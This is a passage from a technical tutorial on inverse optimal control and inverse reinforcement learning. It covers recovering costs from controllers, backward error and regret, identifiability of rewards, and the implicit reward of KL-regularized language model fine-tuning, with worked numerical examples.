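with u = 0 where b is zero. Under this law V falls at the rate √(a² + |b|⁴), and under half of it V still falls, at the rate ½(√(a² + |b|⁴) − a). That second rate is the state cost. The weight on u'u now depends on the state, and is small where the plant needs strong control.

For the cubic plant, take V = ½x², so that a = x⁴ and b = x. The formula gives

u = −x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1).

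In a one-state problem, we can rescale the cost so that the weight on u² is 1. The recovered cost is then x² + u², a standard quadratic cost, and the formula gives the control law that exactly minimizes it. At x = 2 this law applies a force of about 16.2, compared with 10 for the cancelling law. Unlike the cancelling law, it remains stable when its gain is halved.

With more states, the weight on control usually still depends on the state, and the guarantee is weaker. Multiplying all the controls by a common factor above ½ is still safe because V still falls. Separate factors are also safe if the weight matrix is diagonal. The phase guarantee can fail because the frequency calculation requires a constant weight.

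The method now covers plants with input limits. *Unifying Controller Design for Stabilizing Nonlinear Systems with Norm-Bounded Control Inputs* (2024) describes a family of stabilizing laws for such plants and proves that each one is optimal for some objective by checking that half the control still decreases V.

An even simpler choice works for plants with an energy function H that never rises without control. The law u = −κg'∇H extracts energy and is optimal for every positive κ, with V = 2κH. *Nonlinear systems and passivity* (2025) starts from a law of this kind and identifies a cost for which it is optimal, under a condition that the paper notes can be restrictive.

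Such a law may still perform badly. With slight friction, the cart's acceleration is u − 0.01w, where w is its velocity. For any quadratic H that never increases when u = 0, the position gain is less than 1% of the velocity gain. One closed-loop root then lies between −0.01 and 0 however large κ is, so part of the motion takes more than 100 time units to shrink by a factor of e. The gain (1, 2) brings the same cart back within a few time units and is also optimal for a standard cost.

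### The objection that the cost is an afterthought

Grüne asks why it matters that a controller optimizes some cost when the designer has little say over which one, and answers that optimal laws have useful properties, above all robustness. The margin proofs support this answer. They use only the sign of l and the form of the control penalty, so any cost that meets those two conditions gives the same guarantee, even if it was chosen for convenience.

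Designers may also have no particular state cost in mind. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, they usually want a stable loop, enough damping to settle quickly, and a penalty on control energy so that actuators do not saturate. Only the penalty specifies a term in the cost, so Rodrigues and colleagues solve for the state cost together with the controller.

But the objection is right about what the cost means. The state cost for the Van der Pol oscillator, x₁²x₂², is zero whenever the velocity is zero, so it does not penalize resting far from the target. Any law that makes V decrease can also be made optimal by doubling it, because the doubled law satisfies the half-gain condition. The cancelling law for the cubic plant fails the test, but its double, u = −2x³ − 2x, passes with the state cost 4x² + 4x⁴. That objective was not a design goal, and the doubling only makes it safe to halve the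 gain.

Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic (2024), in *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System*, derive a more meaningful cost for a moving tank of viscous liquid. Their linearized model describes the liquid's surface by a partial differential equation, so the state includes a function as well as the tank's position and velocity. They build a family of stabilizing laws from an energy-like functional and show that each is optimal for a quadratic cost if its gain exceeds a critical value, which is always greater than 2. The cost penalizes every departure from rest at the target, including sloshing, and the laws tolerate any increase in gain and some reduction. However, the weights in the cost still depend on the controller's own gain, so raising the gain also changes the objective.

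Karafyllis and colleagues also note that researchers have adapted inverse optimality to safety filters, which override a controller's commands when the state approaches a region it must not enter.

Even when the designer chooses a cost, the controller may optimize a different one. A predictive controller plans over a limited horizon, so it generally does not minimize its cost over an infinite one. Magni and Sepulchre (1997), in *Stability margins of nonlinear receding horizon control via inverse optimality*, used the inverse approach to show that several such controllers still have the stability margins of optimal laws. Their robustness proof uses the recovered cost, which need not match the designer's.

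## Measuring the gap when the fit is inexact or the cost is not the intended one

A gain from tuning, measurement or learning often slightly violates the optimality conditions, and a gain that satisfies them may optimize a cost other than the intended one. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, three numbers describe these gaps. The first is the distance from the gain to the nearest gain that optimizes some allowed cost. The second is the backward error, the distance from the intended cost to the nearest cost that the gain optimizes. The third is the sensitivity of the recovered cost to errors in the gain, which determines how far we can trust the first two.

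### The nearest gain that fits

The cart's controller K = (1, 1) fails the test k₂² ≥ 2k₁. The nearest gain that passes lies on the boundary, where k₁ = k₂²/2, so we minimize

(k₂²/2 − 1)² + (k₂ − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives k₂³ = 2. The nearest passing gain is therefore about (0.794, 1.260), at a distance of 0.332. It optimizes a cost with a weight of 0.63 on squared position and none on velocity.

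This distance depends on the units. The position gain scales with the square of the time unit, and the velocity gain scales with the time unit. If we measure time in units ten times as long, the nearest passing gain, converted back, is about (0.997, 1.412), so almost all the correction is to the velocity gain. The lowest value of the return difference, 0.87 for K = (1, 1), does not depend on the units, so it may be a better summary.

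The distance can also be zero for a gain that fits no cost. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) gives a discrete-time example. Two state variables each halve at every step, the control acts only on x₁, and the law is u = −0.25x₂. The closed loop is stable, but no standard cost makes the law optimal, because it doesn't depend on x₁, the only variable it can influence. If the law also responds to x₁ with a gain of 0.01, a cost exists, but with R = 1 its weight on x₂² must be at least 9.6, compared with about 0.015 on x₁². With a gain of 0.001, the weight on x₂² must be at least 94. Gains that fit a cost come arbitrarily close to the original law, but the weight they require on x₂² grows without limit, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that a nearby gain has a sensible cost.

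Finding the nearest gain that passes is harder than testing a given one, because the set of passing gains is not convex. For the cart, (2, 2) and (0.02, 0.2) both pass, but their average, (1.01, 1.1), fails. The same problem arises in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020), which fits a gain to noisy demonstrations and requires it to be optimal for some quadratic cost. The method alternates between two convex problems, one for K and one for P, Q and R, and may stop at a gain that is not the best one.

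The constraint helps most when data are scarce. On small random plants with four states and two controls, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a controller with infinite cost, but fitting with the constraint never did. However, *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) warns that the constraint can bias the result if the demonstrator is not optimal for any such cost. For example, if someone drives the cart with K = (1, 1), and position and velocity vary equally and independently in the data, a constrained least-squares fit settles at K = (0.794, 1.260), however many demonstrations it uses.

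### Residuals

Residual methods avoid the nonconvex search by holding K fixed and measuring how badly it violates the optimality conditions. In continuous time these conditions are

(A − BK)'P + P(A − BK) + Q + K'RK = 0 and B'P = RK.

The left equation makes x'Px the cost of starting from state x and using K forever. The right equation requires K's action to be the best immediate action, given that K will control the plant afterwards. A common approach enforces the left equation and minimizes the size of B'P − RK, called the stationarity residual. With K fixed, this search is convex, like the one for exact fits.

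For the cart with K = (1, 1) and R = 1, the residual RK − B'P works out as

((1 − q₁₁)/2, −(q₁₁ + q₂₂)/2).

The residual is zero only for q₁₁ = 1 and q₂₂ = −1, the inadmissible weights from Kalman's test. Among admissible weights, q₁₁ = 0.5 and q₂₂ = 0 give the smallest residual, about 0.354. The optimal gain for that cost is (0.707, 1.189), which is 0.349 away from (1, 1). The nearest gain that passes the test is slightly closer, at 0.332, so the residual method does not find it.

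Nguyen and Dao use a different residual for discrete time. They take P from the Riccati equation of a candidate cost and show that the violation of the gain equation equals

(R + B'PB)(K − K_P), up to sign,

where K_P is the candidate's optimal gain. The residual is thus a weighted gap between two gains. Multiplying the whole cost by 0.01 shrinks it a hundredfold without changing either gain, so residuals are comparable only after fixing the scale of the cost.

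Nguyen and Dao use residuals because the exact equations may have no solution when K is estimated from data. This is almost unavoidable with several controls if R is fixed at the identity. In continuous time, KB must then be exactly symmetric, and nearly any estimation error breaks the symmetry. For time-varying gains on a finite horizon, Li and colleagues handle the same difficulty by choosing the admissible cost with the smallest control residual, a problem they reduce to a quadratic program.

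A small residual shows that the controller nearly optimizes some cost. It says nothing about whether anyone wanted that cost.

### Backward error in cost space

Suppose the designer intended Q = I and R = 1 for the cart, and the finished controller has gain K = (1, 2). Every standard cost that this gain optimizes is s times a cost with R = 1, q₁₁ = 1, q₂₂ = 2 and some q₁₂ between −√2 and √2. The distance between two costs is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their matrix entries. Dividing it by √3, the size of the intended cost, gives the relative distance.

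The best choice of q₁₂ is zero. The squared distance is then

2(s − 1)² + (2s − 1)²,

which has its minimum of 1/3 at s = 2/3. The nearest cost has weights of 2/3 on squared position, 4/3 on squared velocity and 2/3 on control, and the relative backward error is one third. Had we insisted on R = 1, we would have found 58%. Rescaling removes part of that error at no price, because the overall scale of a cost has no effect on behavior.

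In general, we minimize the distance from (Q, R) to the intended matrices over all costs that satisfy the linear matrix inequalities for the given K. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. Palan and colleagues similarly suggest using prior knowledge of Q and R by adding a penalty that pulls the recovered matrices towards the prior values.

Every stabilizing gain optimizes some cost with a cross term, so finding such a cost is informative only if we also measure how far it is from the intended one. If we write Q, R and S as a single symmetric matrix, in which each entry of S appears twice, the nearest cost that K = (1, 2) optimizes is 26% away from the intended one. For K = (1, 1), which fits no standard cost, the nearest is 62% away.

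### Why a large backward error can be harmless

Regret is the extra cost of using a controller, measured on the intended objective. For K = (1, 2), the left-hand equation of the previous pair, solved with the intended Q and R, gives a cost of 1.75 from a unit displacement at rest and 1.75 from a unit velocity at the mark, or 3.5 in total. The optimal gain, (1, √3), has a total cost of 2√3, or about 3.464, so the regret is only about 1%, although the backward error is 33%.

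Much of the difference arises because the optimal gain depends only weakly on the incorrect weight. The velocity gain is √(q₂₂ + 2√q₁₁), so doubling q₂₂ from 1 to 2 raises it by only 15%, from 1.732 to 2. The excess cost is the integral of the squared difference between the two controllers' actions along the cart's actual path. The actions differ by 0.268 times the velocity, so the excess is 0.268², or 0.072, times the integral of squared velocity. That integral, summed over the two starts, is only 0.5, which gives an excess of 0.036.

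The regret varies with the starting state. It is 2.5% for a cart that is one unit from its mark and approaching it at unit speed, because the optimal cost is lower from that state, with no reduction in the excess cost.

A controller can also have a small backward error but a large regret. For the system dx/dt = u with R = 1 and an intended weight of 0.0001 on x², the optimal gain is 0.01. A controller with gain 0.1 is optimal for a weight of 0.01, which is 100 times the intended weight. The backward error is still only about 1%, because the change of 0.0099 is small relative to R. Yet the controller's cost on the intended objective is about five times the minimum.

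Comparing the two costs by their ratio avoids this problem. Suppose that, after rescaling, the recovered running cost is between 1 and ρ times the intended one for every state and action. The controller's total intended cost is then at most its total recovered cost. Because the controller is optimal for the recovered cost, this is at most the recovered cost of the intended optimum, which is at most ρ times the intended minimum. The regret is therefore at most (ρ − 1) × 100% of that minimum.

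For dx/dt = u this gives ρ = 100, a clear warning. For K = (1, 2) it gives ρ = 2, which guarantees a regret of at most 100%, though the actual regret is 1%. The bound does better on the opening section's example, where the designer wanted weights of 1 and 2 and tuning produced K = (1.1, 2.1). There ρ is 1.21, which guarantees a regret of at most 21%, and the actual regret over the same two starting states is 0.23%. The bound is loose because it does not account for how weakly the gain responds to the weights or which states the cart visits.

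The table compares three controllers for the cart under the intended cost, Q = I and R = 1. Regret is computed over the two unit starting states.

| Gain | Distance to nearest passing gain | Backward error, no cross term | Backward error, cross term allowed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 33% | 26% | 1% |
| (1, 1.42) | 0 | 57% | 33% | 2% |
| (1, 1) | 0.332 | no such cost | 62% | 15% |

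When the linear plant and the intended cost are known, solving two matrix equations gives the regret directly, without the backward error. The backward error is more useful when the intended weights are uncertain. If the designer could not have said whether velocity should count as much as position or twice as much, then K = (1, 2) is exactly optimal for a cost that the designer might equally well have chosen.

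### How errors in the gain affect the recovered cost

The recovered velocity weight is q₂₂ = k₂² − 2k₁, a difference between two numbers that may be nearly equal. For K = (1, 1.42), the weight is 2.0164 − 2 = 0.0164. It falls to zero if the true k₂ is 0.41% lower, and to −0.024 if k₂ is 1% lower, in which case the controller fits no standard cost.

A small relative error in k₂ causes a relative error in q₂₂ that is 2k₂²/q₂₂ times as large. This factor is about 246 at K = (1, 1.42) but only 4 at K = (1, 2). For the position weight, k₁², a small relative error in k₁ is only doubled, whatever the gain. Near the boundary of the passing set, a small error in the gain can change the result of any yes-or-no test. The distance to that boundary shows how precisely we need to know the gain, and from K = (1, 1.42) it is about 0.005.

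The weight changes sign but moves by only 0.04, while the position and control weights are both 1. The error changes the answer to whether the controller is exactly optimal for some cost, but it barely changes the regret on the intended cost.

### Why noise biases simple fits

If we observe a controller only through its trajectories, measurement noise can bias the recovered cost. Take dx/dt = u with R = 1 and the controller u = −x, which is optimal for a weight of 1 on x². Suppose we record the action exactly, but the recorded state contains independent noise with 10% of the state's variance. For a weight q on x², the optimal controller is u = −√q·x. Fitting √q to the recorded data by least squares gives a value that tends to 1/1.1, so q ≈ 0.83. This estimate is 17% too low, and more data of the same kind does not correct it.

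Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent. According to Zhang and colleagues, Aswani and colleagues found this flaw in two well-known residual methods. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) gives the same warning about methods that minimize violations of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum. An alternative is to search for the cost whose predicted behavior best matches the observations. This usually requires solving a forward control problem for every candidate cost, which Li and colleagues describe as a computational bottleneck.

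Zhang and colleagues proved that their estimator of Q, which assumes a finite horizon and a known R, is consistent, and it outperformed one of the residual methods in simulations. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) tests another consistent method on 400 linear-quadratic problems, and the errors in the recovered weights cluster near zero. The plant in these tests is the cart, sampled every 0.1 time units, with small random disturbances. Q is diagonal and the overall scale is fixed, which leaves two unknowns to recover from a gain with two entries.

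### Three indices for conditioning

Recovery becomes harder if the plant is also unknown. Suppose a state decays as e⁻ᵗ under the law u = −2x. The plant could be dx/dt = x + u or dx/dt = u/2. With R = 1, the recovered weight on x² is 0 for the first plant and 4 for the second, and we cannot distinguish the two plants by observing the same closed loop further.

Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026) resolve this ambiguity by using a finite horizon in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*. The optimal gain K(t) then usually changes over time, while A and B stay fixed. B can therefore be found from how the closed-loop matrix A − BK(t) changes with K(t), and A can then be found from B.

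Their method works from several noisy trajectories that start in different states.

1. Average neighboring samples to reduce the noise, and estimate K(t) at each time by regressing the actions on the states.
2. Estimate the closed-loop matrix from changes in the state over short windows.
3. Use the variation in K(t) to separate A from B.
4. Find the Q and R with the smallest stationarity residual, by semidefinite programming.

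Each main stage has an index that measures its conditioning. c_X is the smallest eigenvalue, over the whole horizon, of the matrix XX', where the columns of X are the states of the different trajectories at one time. It is small if the trajectories barely explore some direction of the state space. c_AB is the smallest eigenvalue of the integral of ΔK(t)ΔK(t)', where ΔK(t) is the gain's departure from its time average. It is zero if the gain is constant, or if some combination of the controls has a constant gain. c_QRH is the smallest residual that a unit-size change in the weights can produce. If it is zero, the weights can change in some way without affecting the optimality conditions.

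Yu and colleagues prove that exact data determine the plant and the cost uniquely if both c_AB and c_QRH are positive. If Q is positive definite, a positive c_QRH is also necessary. The theorem assumes that the plant is stabilizable, that B has full column rank, that the starting states span the state space, that the trace of R is fixed, and that the terminal weight is a known multiple of Q. The last assumption rules out the trade-off between running and terminal costs described earlier for finite horizons, but it requires knowing the multiple in practice.

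The error bound for the cost has the same structure as the rule for linear equations in the opening section:

error in the weights ≤ 2 × (residual of the true cost) / (c_QRH − δ).

The residual here is the amount by which the true weights violate the equations built from estimated quantities, and δ bounds the error in those equations. The bound holds only while δ is smaller than c_QRH. Similar bounds for the earlier stages contain 1/c_X and 1/c_AB, and an error at one stage carries over to the next. Some of the constants grow exponentially with the horizon length, so the bounds are more useful for showing what makes recovery fail than for predicting the size of the error.

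A long time window blurs changes in the closed-loop matrix, but a short one amplifies noise because the method divides small differences by the window's length. The estimates converge to the true plant and cost if the window shrinks to zero and the smoothing errors shrink faster than the window. Yu and colleagues assume independent measurement noise and no random disturbance to the plant.

### What the experiments found

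Yu and colleagues first tested the method on two masses joined by springs and dampers, a plant with four states and two controls. The measurement noise had a thousandth of the signal's power. The median error in the weights was about 10% of their overall size with 30 trajectories and about 5% with 1,000. The additional trajectories therefore roughly halved the error, whereas averaging independent errors would normally reduce them almost sixfold.

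Yu and colleagues then compared their method with an otherwise identical version that estimates A and B by ordinary regression. On a chain of six masses, with noise at 1% of the signal's power, using the variation in the gain cut the squared error in the weights by about 65%. On another plant with four states, it cut the squared mismatch between reconstructed and true trajectories by a factor of about 100. They present the comparison as a check on one stage of their method and do not claim to beat every way of identifying a plant.

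The most informative experiment used deliberately poor data. One setting included only the first 0.2 seconds of a four-second horizon, with eight trajectories that started close to the origin. All three indices fell sharply, and c_QRH was zero to the precision reported. The squared mismatch between reconstructed and true trajectories was 93% of the squared size of the trajectories. Another setting used the full data to estimate the plant but only the first 3% of the horizon to recover the cost. The plant estimate remained good and c_AB stayed high, but c_QRH fell to 0.056 and the recovered cost became much less accurate. The indices showed which stage had failed. The first setting needed longer or more varied observations, and better software would not have fixed it.

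None of the indices tests whether the demonstrator was optimal. When the estimated c_QRH is positive, the final step returns exactly one cost, even if no admissible cost explains the behavior. To detect this, a user needs to check the residual as well as the indices.

### Wrong costs that predict the right actions

Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study how much a predictive controller's actions reveal about its cost. When there are no constraints and the cost has no linear terms, the control law is a constant gain matrix with mn entries, for m controls and n states, so no amount of data can determine more than mn independent cost parameters. For the cart, that limit is two, although Q alone has three parameters.

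If a new state is a linear combination of states already observed, its action adds no information about the cost, because every cost that fits the earlier actions predicts the same action there. Once the observed states span the state space, any cost that fits their actions predicts every action correctly, even if it is the wrong cost. Until then, the prediction error at a new state grows at most in proportion to the state's distance from the span of the observed states.

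This guarantee holds only while the plant and the planning horizon stay the same. Jin and colleagues tested a change of horizon on the cart, which was sampled every 0.2 time units. They inferred Q from eight exact observations of a controller that planned ten steps ahead, and the recovered matrix differed from the true one by about 11%. They then asked what the controller would do at 1,000 new states if it planned only four or two steps ahead.

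Solving the control problem again with the recovered cost gave mean errors of 0.16 for a horizon of four steps and 0.38 for two. Copying the original gain gave errors of 0.70 and 1.86, because the gain does not adjust to the new horizon. Errors of 5% in the recorded actions hardly changed these results. The recovered cost predicted the actions at the new horizons better than the gain did, although it was not the true cost and its predictions were no longer exact.

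## Recovering the reward that a trained policy optimizes

Most trained policies act in settings that no pair of matrices A and B can describe. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the policy π observes the state s and picks an action a with probability π(a|s), and the system moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward R(s, a, s′) replaces the cost. The policy's score is the expected sum of its rewards, with each step weighted γ times as much as the one before, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward, given the policy.

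### Which rewards fit the same policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem formally in 2000. They already recognized that a policy does not determine its reward, as Skalse and Abate recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The simplest example is a constant reward. If every step gives a reward of 1, every policy has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including one that acts at random. A search for any reward that makes a given policy optimal can therefore return this constant reward.

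Potential shaping produces other rewards that fit, though the reason is less obvious. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy. The position-times-velocity term that we could add to the cart's cost without changing the best gain works the same way.

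A second harmless change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its expected reward. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 1 either way is equivalent to a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Skalse and Abate call this redistribution. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

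Many more changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy without preserving the ranking. We can choose any function ψ of the state as the new value function, then set the rewards so that the expected reward plus γ times the expected next ψ equals ψ(s) for the optimal actions and is less than ψ(s) for all others. With ψ = 0, the reward is zero for the actions that the policy takes and negative for all others. This works for any deterministic policy because we build the reward from the policy, much as a free cross term let us build a cost from any stabilizing gain.

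How much a policy reveals about its reward depends on how the reward determines the policy. Most IRL methods assume one of three behavioral models. The first is that the policy is optimal. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that the policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(v/α), where v is the best long-run score available after that action. The third, maximum causal entropy, is that the policy maximizes reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. The third model favors plans that still work after a mistake. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveler who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections.

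A noisy policy reveals more about the reward than an optimal one. In a single decision among three actions, the first action is best under both the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), so the optimal policy is the same for both. A maximum-entropy policy with α = 1 takes the second action 26% of the time under the first reward and 3.5% under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, if α is known, either noisy model determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The recovered reward ranks every policy correctly as long as the environment stays the same.

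That guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Suppose one action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and another always gives a reward of 1. If the reward is 1,000 for A and −1,000 for B, the first action has an expected reward of zero, and the same is true if the two values are swapped. The second action is therefore optimal under both reward functions. But if the probability of A rises to 51%, the first action's expected reward becomes 20 under one reward function and −20 under the other, so it is now optimal under only one of them. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, reward functions that fit the same behavior can lead to different behavior.

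### A distance between rewards

Measuring the error in a recovered reward requires a distance between rewards, and comparing their entries directly can mislead. R and 100R are far apart but rank policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close but rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate's STARC distances (for "standardised reward comparison") remove the harmless differences before comparing. Their standard version has three steps.

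1. Among all rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the distance between the results.

The distance ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. For a single repeated decision, step 1 subtracts the average reward. In that case, the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) are 0.65 apart, even though the same action is best under both.

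The distance limits how much we can lose by trusting the wrong reward. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, and we replace a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that scores at least as well on R₂. Writing J₁ for the score on R₁, Skalse and Abate prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance(R₁, R₂),

where the constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for the worst pair of policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible scores. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

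The distance in the example is large because the bound covers partial as well as full optimization. Fully optimizing (3, 0, 2) means picking the first action, which loses nothing on (3, 2, 0). But switching from the second action to the third gains 2 on the wrong reward and loses 2 on the true one.

### Wrong assumptions about behavior

So far we have assumed that the behavioral model is correct. Models of people never quite are, and Skalse and Abate work out which errors each model tolerates. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy still recovers the right ranking of policies if it has the wrong value of α, but no other error is safe in general. If we only need the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

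Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for any continuous behavioral model, two policies can be arbitrarily close while their rewards are almost as far apart as the STARC distance allows. For example, with α = 1, a noisy agent choosing between two actions picks the first 50.025% of the time if that action has a reward of 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if the second action has that reward instead. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet an observer needs about four million choices just to reduce the standard error to 0.025 percentage points.

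This theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because mistaking one reward for the other in the example loses only 0.001 per choice, even though that is all the reward that depends on the agent's choices. STARC divides each reward by its norm, so it treats a trivial preference like a strong one. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not help, because a reward can be large even when the part that affects decisions is tiny.

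Even a small error in the discount can cause a large error in the recovered reward. Shaping that cancels exactly at a discount of 0.99 leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step when the discount is 0.98, and Φ can be as large as we like. Skalse and Abate prove that even the slightest error in the discount or the transition probabilities can make the distance between the recovered reward and the true one at least 0.5, or arbitrarily close to 0.5. They conclude that IRL is a risky way to learn what people want. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards in advance might help, provided the restricted set still contains the true one.

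Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied whether the behavioral model can also be learned from the data, and in 2018 proved several impossibility results, which Skalse and Abate summarize. If a method learns both the reward and the behavioral model from one stream of behavior, degenerate solutions always exist, and preferring the simplest joint explanation does not remove them. For example, an agent that picks the best action for R behaves exactly like one that picks the worst action for −R, and the second explanation adds only a couple of minus signs.

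We know more about a trained AI policy than an observer of human behavior knows about a person. The developer chose the form of the training objective, including any penalty and its weight, so we don't have to infer these from behavior. We are still uncertain whether training reached the optimum of that objective, but a backward-error calculation can address this without assuming that it did.

### Do a language model's logits fix its reward?

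A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions are tokens, the word fragments it can write next. The network gives each token a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, describe a method that trains a model on rewards derived from its own outputs. They treat the logit f(s, a) as the long-run value of token a under the maximum causal entropy model, and recover the reward as

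r(s, a) = f(s, a) − γV(s′), with V(s) = α log Σ exp(f(s, a)/α),

where the sum runs over all tokens a. They accept that potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But they argue that the normalization in the softmax "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity", so that the recovered reward is the unique one with the smallest norm.

The argument fails because normalization fixes the probabilities and leaves the logits free to shift. Add any number C(s) to every logit in the context s. The softmax gives the same probabilities as before, but V(s) rises by C(s), and the recovered reward changes by

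C(s) − γC(s′).

This is potential shaping with Φ = −C, so two networks that produce identical text can yield different rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorem on the maximum-entropy model implies that this is unavoidable.

Suppose the answer is a single token with two options, and α = 1. Two networks with logits (2, 1) and (5, 4) both give the options probabilities of 73% and 27%. Since nothing follows the answer, the recovered rewards equal the logits, so they differ even though the policy is the same. The smallest reward that gives this policy is (0.5, −0.5), which neither network produces. We could adopt the smallest reward as a convention, but we would learn nothing more about the model. The mistake need not harm the training method, because shaping does not change which policy is best.

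### The exact inverse for KL-regularized training

Developers often fine-tune a language model by rewarding good answers while penalizing departures from a starting model, the reference policy π₀. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, where KL(q‖π₀) is the average of log(q/π₀) over answers drawn from q. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. If we fix the prompt and treat each complete answer y as a single action, the score of a policy q is

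F(q) = Σ q(y)r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π₀(y)).

For this objective the inverse problem has an exact solution in one line. Given a finished policy π, define its implicit reward as

r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now score any policy q on r̂ + c, where c is a constant. The terms in log π₀ cancel, and

F(q) = c + β Σ q(y) log(π(y)/q(y)) = c − β KL(q‖π).

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = π, so π is the unique optimum. As with the completed square for linear controllers, the objective is a constant minus a penalty for departing from the policy we started with.

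No other reward fits. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the optimal policy for any reward r:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = r̂(y) + β log Z, so r can differ from the implicit reward only by a constant. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since a model cannot swap one prompt for another.

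Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula into a training method. They assume that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so the unknown constant cancels. They then put the implicit reward directly into the preference model and fit the policy to people's choices, without training a separate reward model. Their formula selects the reward for which Z = 1, a convention that cannot be inferred from behavior. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same implicit reward to learn from automatic checks. It ranks one program above another if the first passes every test that the second passes and at least one more.

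The inverse requires only that π and π₀ can produce the same set of answers. If π never gives an answer that π₀ sometimes gives, the implicit reward of that answer is minus infinity, so no finite reward fits. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so a language model that samples from its full distribution meets the condition.

The calculation therefore always succeeds, so we learn nothing from its success alone. Even if training stopped too early or rewarded the wrong answers, the resulting policy is the exact and unique optimum for its implicit reward. That reward also depends on the β and reference policy that the analyst supplies. Halving β halves it, and changing the reference policy gives a different reward. As with a free cross term, the recovered objective is informative only when we compare it with one that somebody chose beforehand.

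### One prompt with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β = 0.1. The intended reward favors the first answer and treats the other two alike.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Trained policy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Intended reward | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Implicit reward | 0.0336 | −0.0405 | −0.0693 |
| Intended minus implicit | 0.0164 | −0.0095 | 0.0193 |

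A constant difference between the two rewards does not change which policy is optimal, so we subtract the constant that minimizes the largest remaining error. That constant is the midpoint between −0.0095 and 0.0193, and the largest remaining error is half the spread of the bottom row, ε = 0.0144. This is the backward error, since the trained policy is exactly optimal for a reward within 0.0144 of the intended one on every answer.

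The best policy for the intended reward is about (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). It keeps the reference policy's ratio of 3 to 2 between the second and third answers because the intended reward is the same for both. The trained policy has a ratio of 2 to 1, so its implicit reward is higher for the second answer than for the third.

On the intended objective, the reference policy scores 0, the trained policy 0.0115 and the best policy 0.0120. The regret is 0.0005, or about 4% of the possible improvement over the reference.

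The policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) mostly gives one of the answers that the developer wanted to discourage. It is also exactly optimal for its implicit reward, but its error ε is 0.20 and its regret is 0.136, more than ten times the available improvement.

The STARC distance is 0.14 for the original trained policy if we treat the prompt as a single repeated decision. It does not replace ε here, because its regret bound applies to expected reward without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the reward's scale affects which policy is best. Multiplying the intended reward by 10 leaves the STARC distance unchanged, but it raises the best policy's probability of giving the first answer from 73% to 99.995%.

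### From reward error to regret

The regret in the example has a general upper bound. Let π\* be the best policy for the intended reward r. The inverse formula, applied to π\*, shows that the regret of the trained policy is β KL(π‖π\*). Write d(y) = r(y) − r̂(y) for the bottom row of the table. Since π is proportional to π₀ exp(r̂/β) and π\* to π₀ exp(r/β), we can obtain π\* by multiplying each π(y) by exp(d(y)/β) and rescaling. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

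regret = β log E[exp(d/β)] − E[d],

where E is the average over answers drawn from the trained policy.

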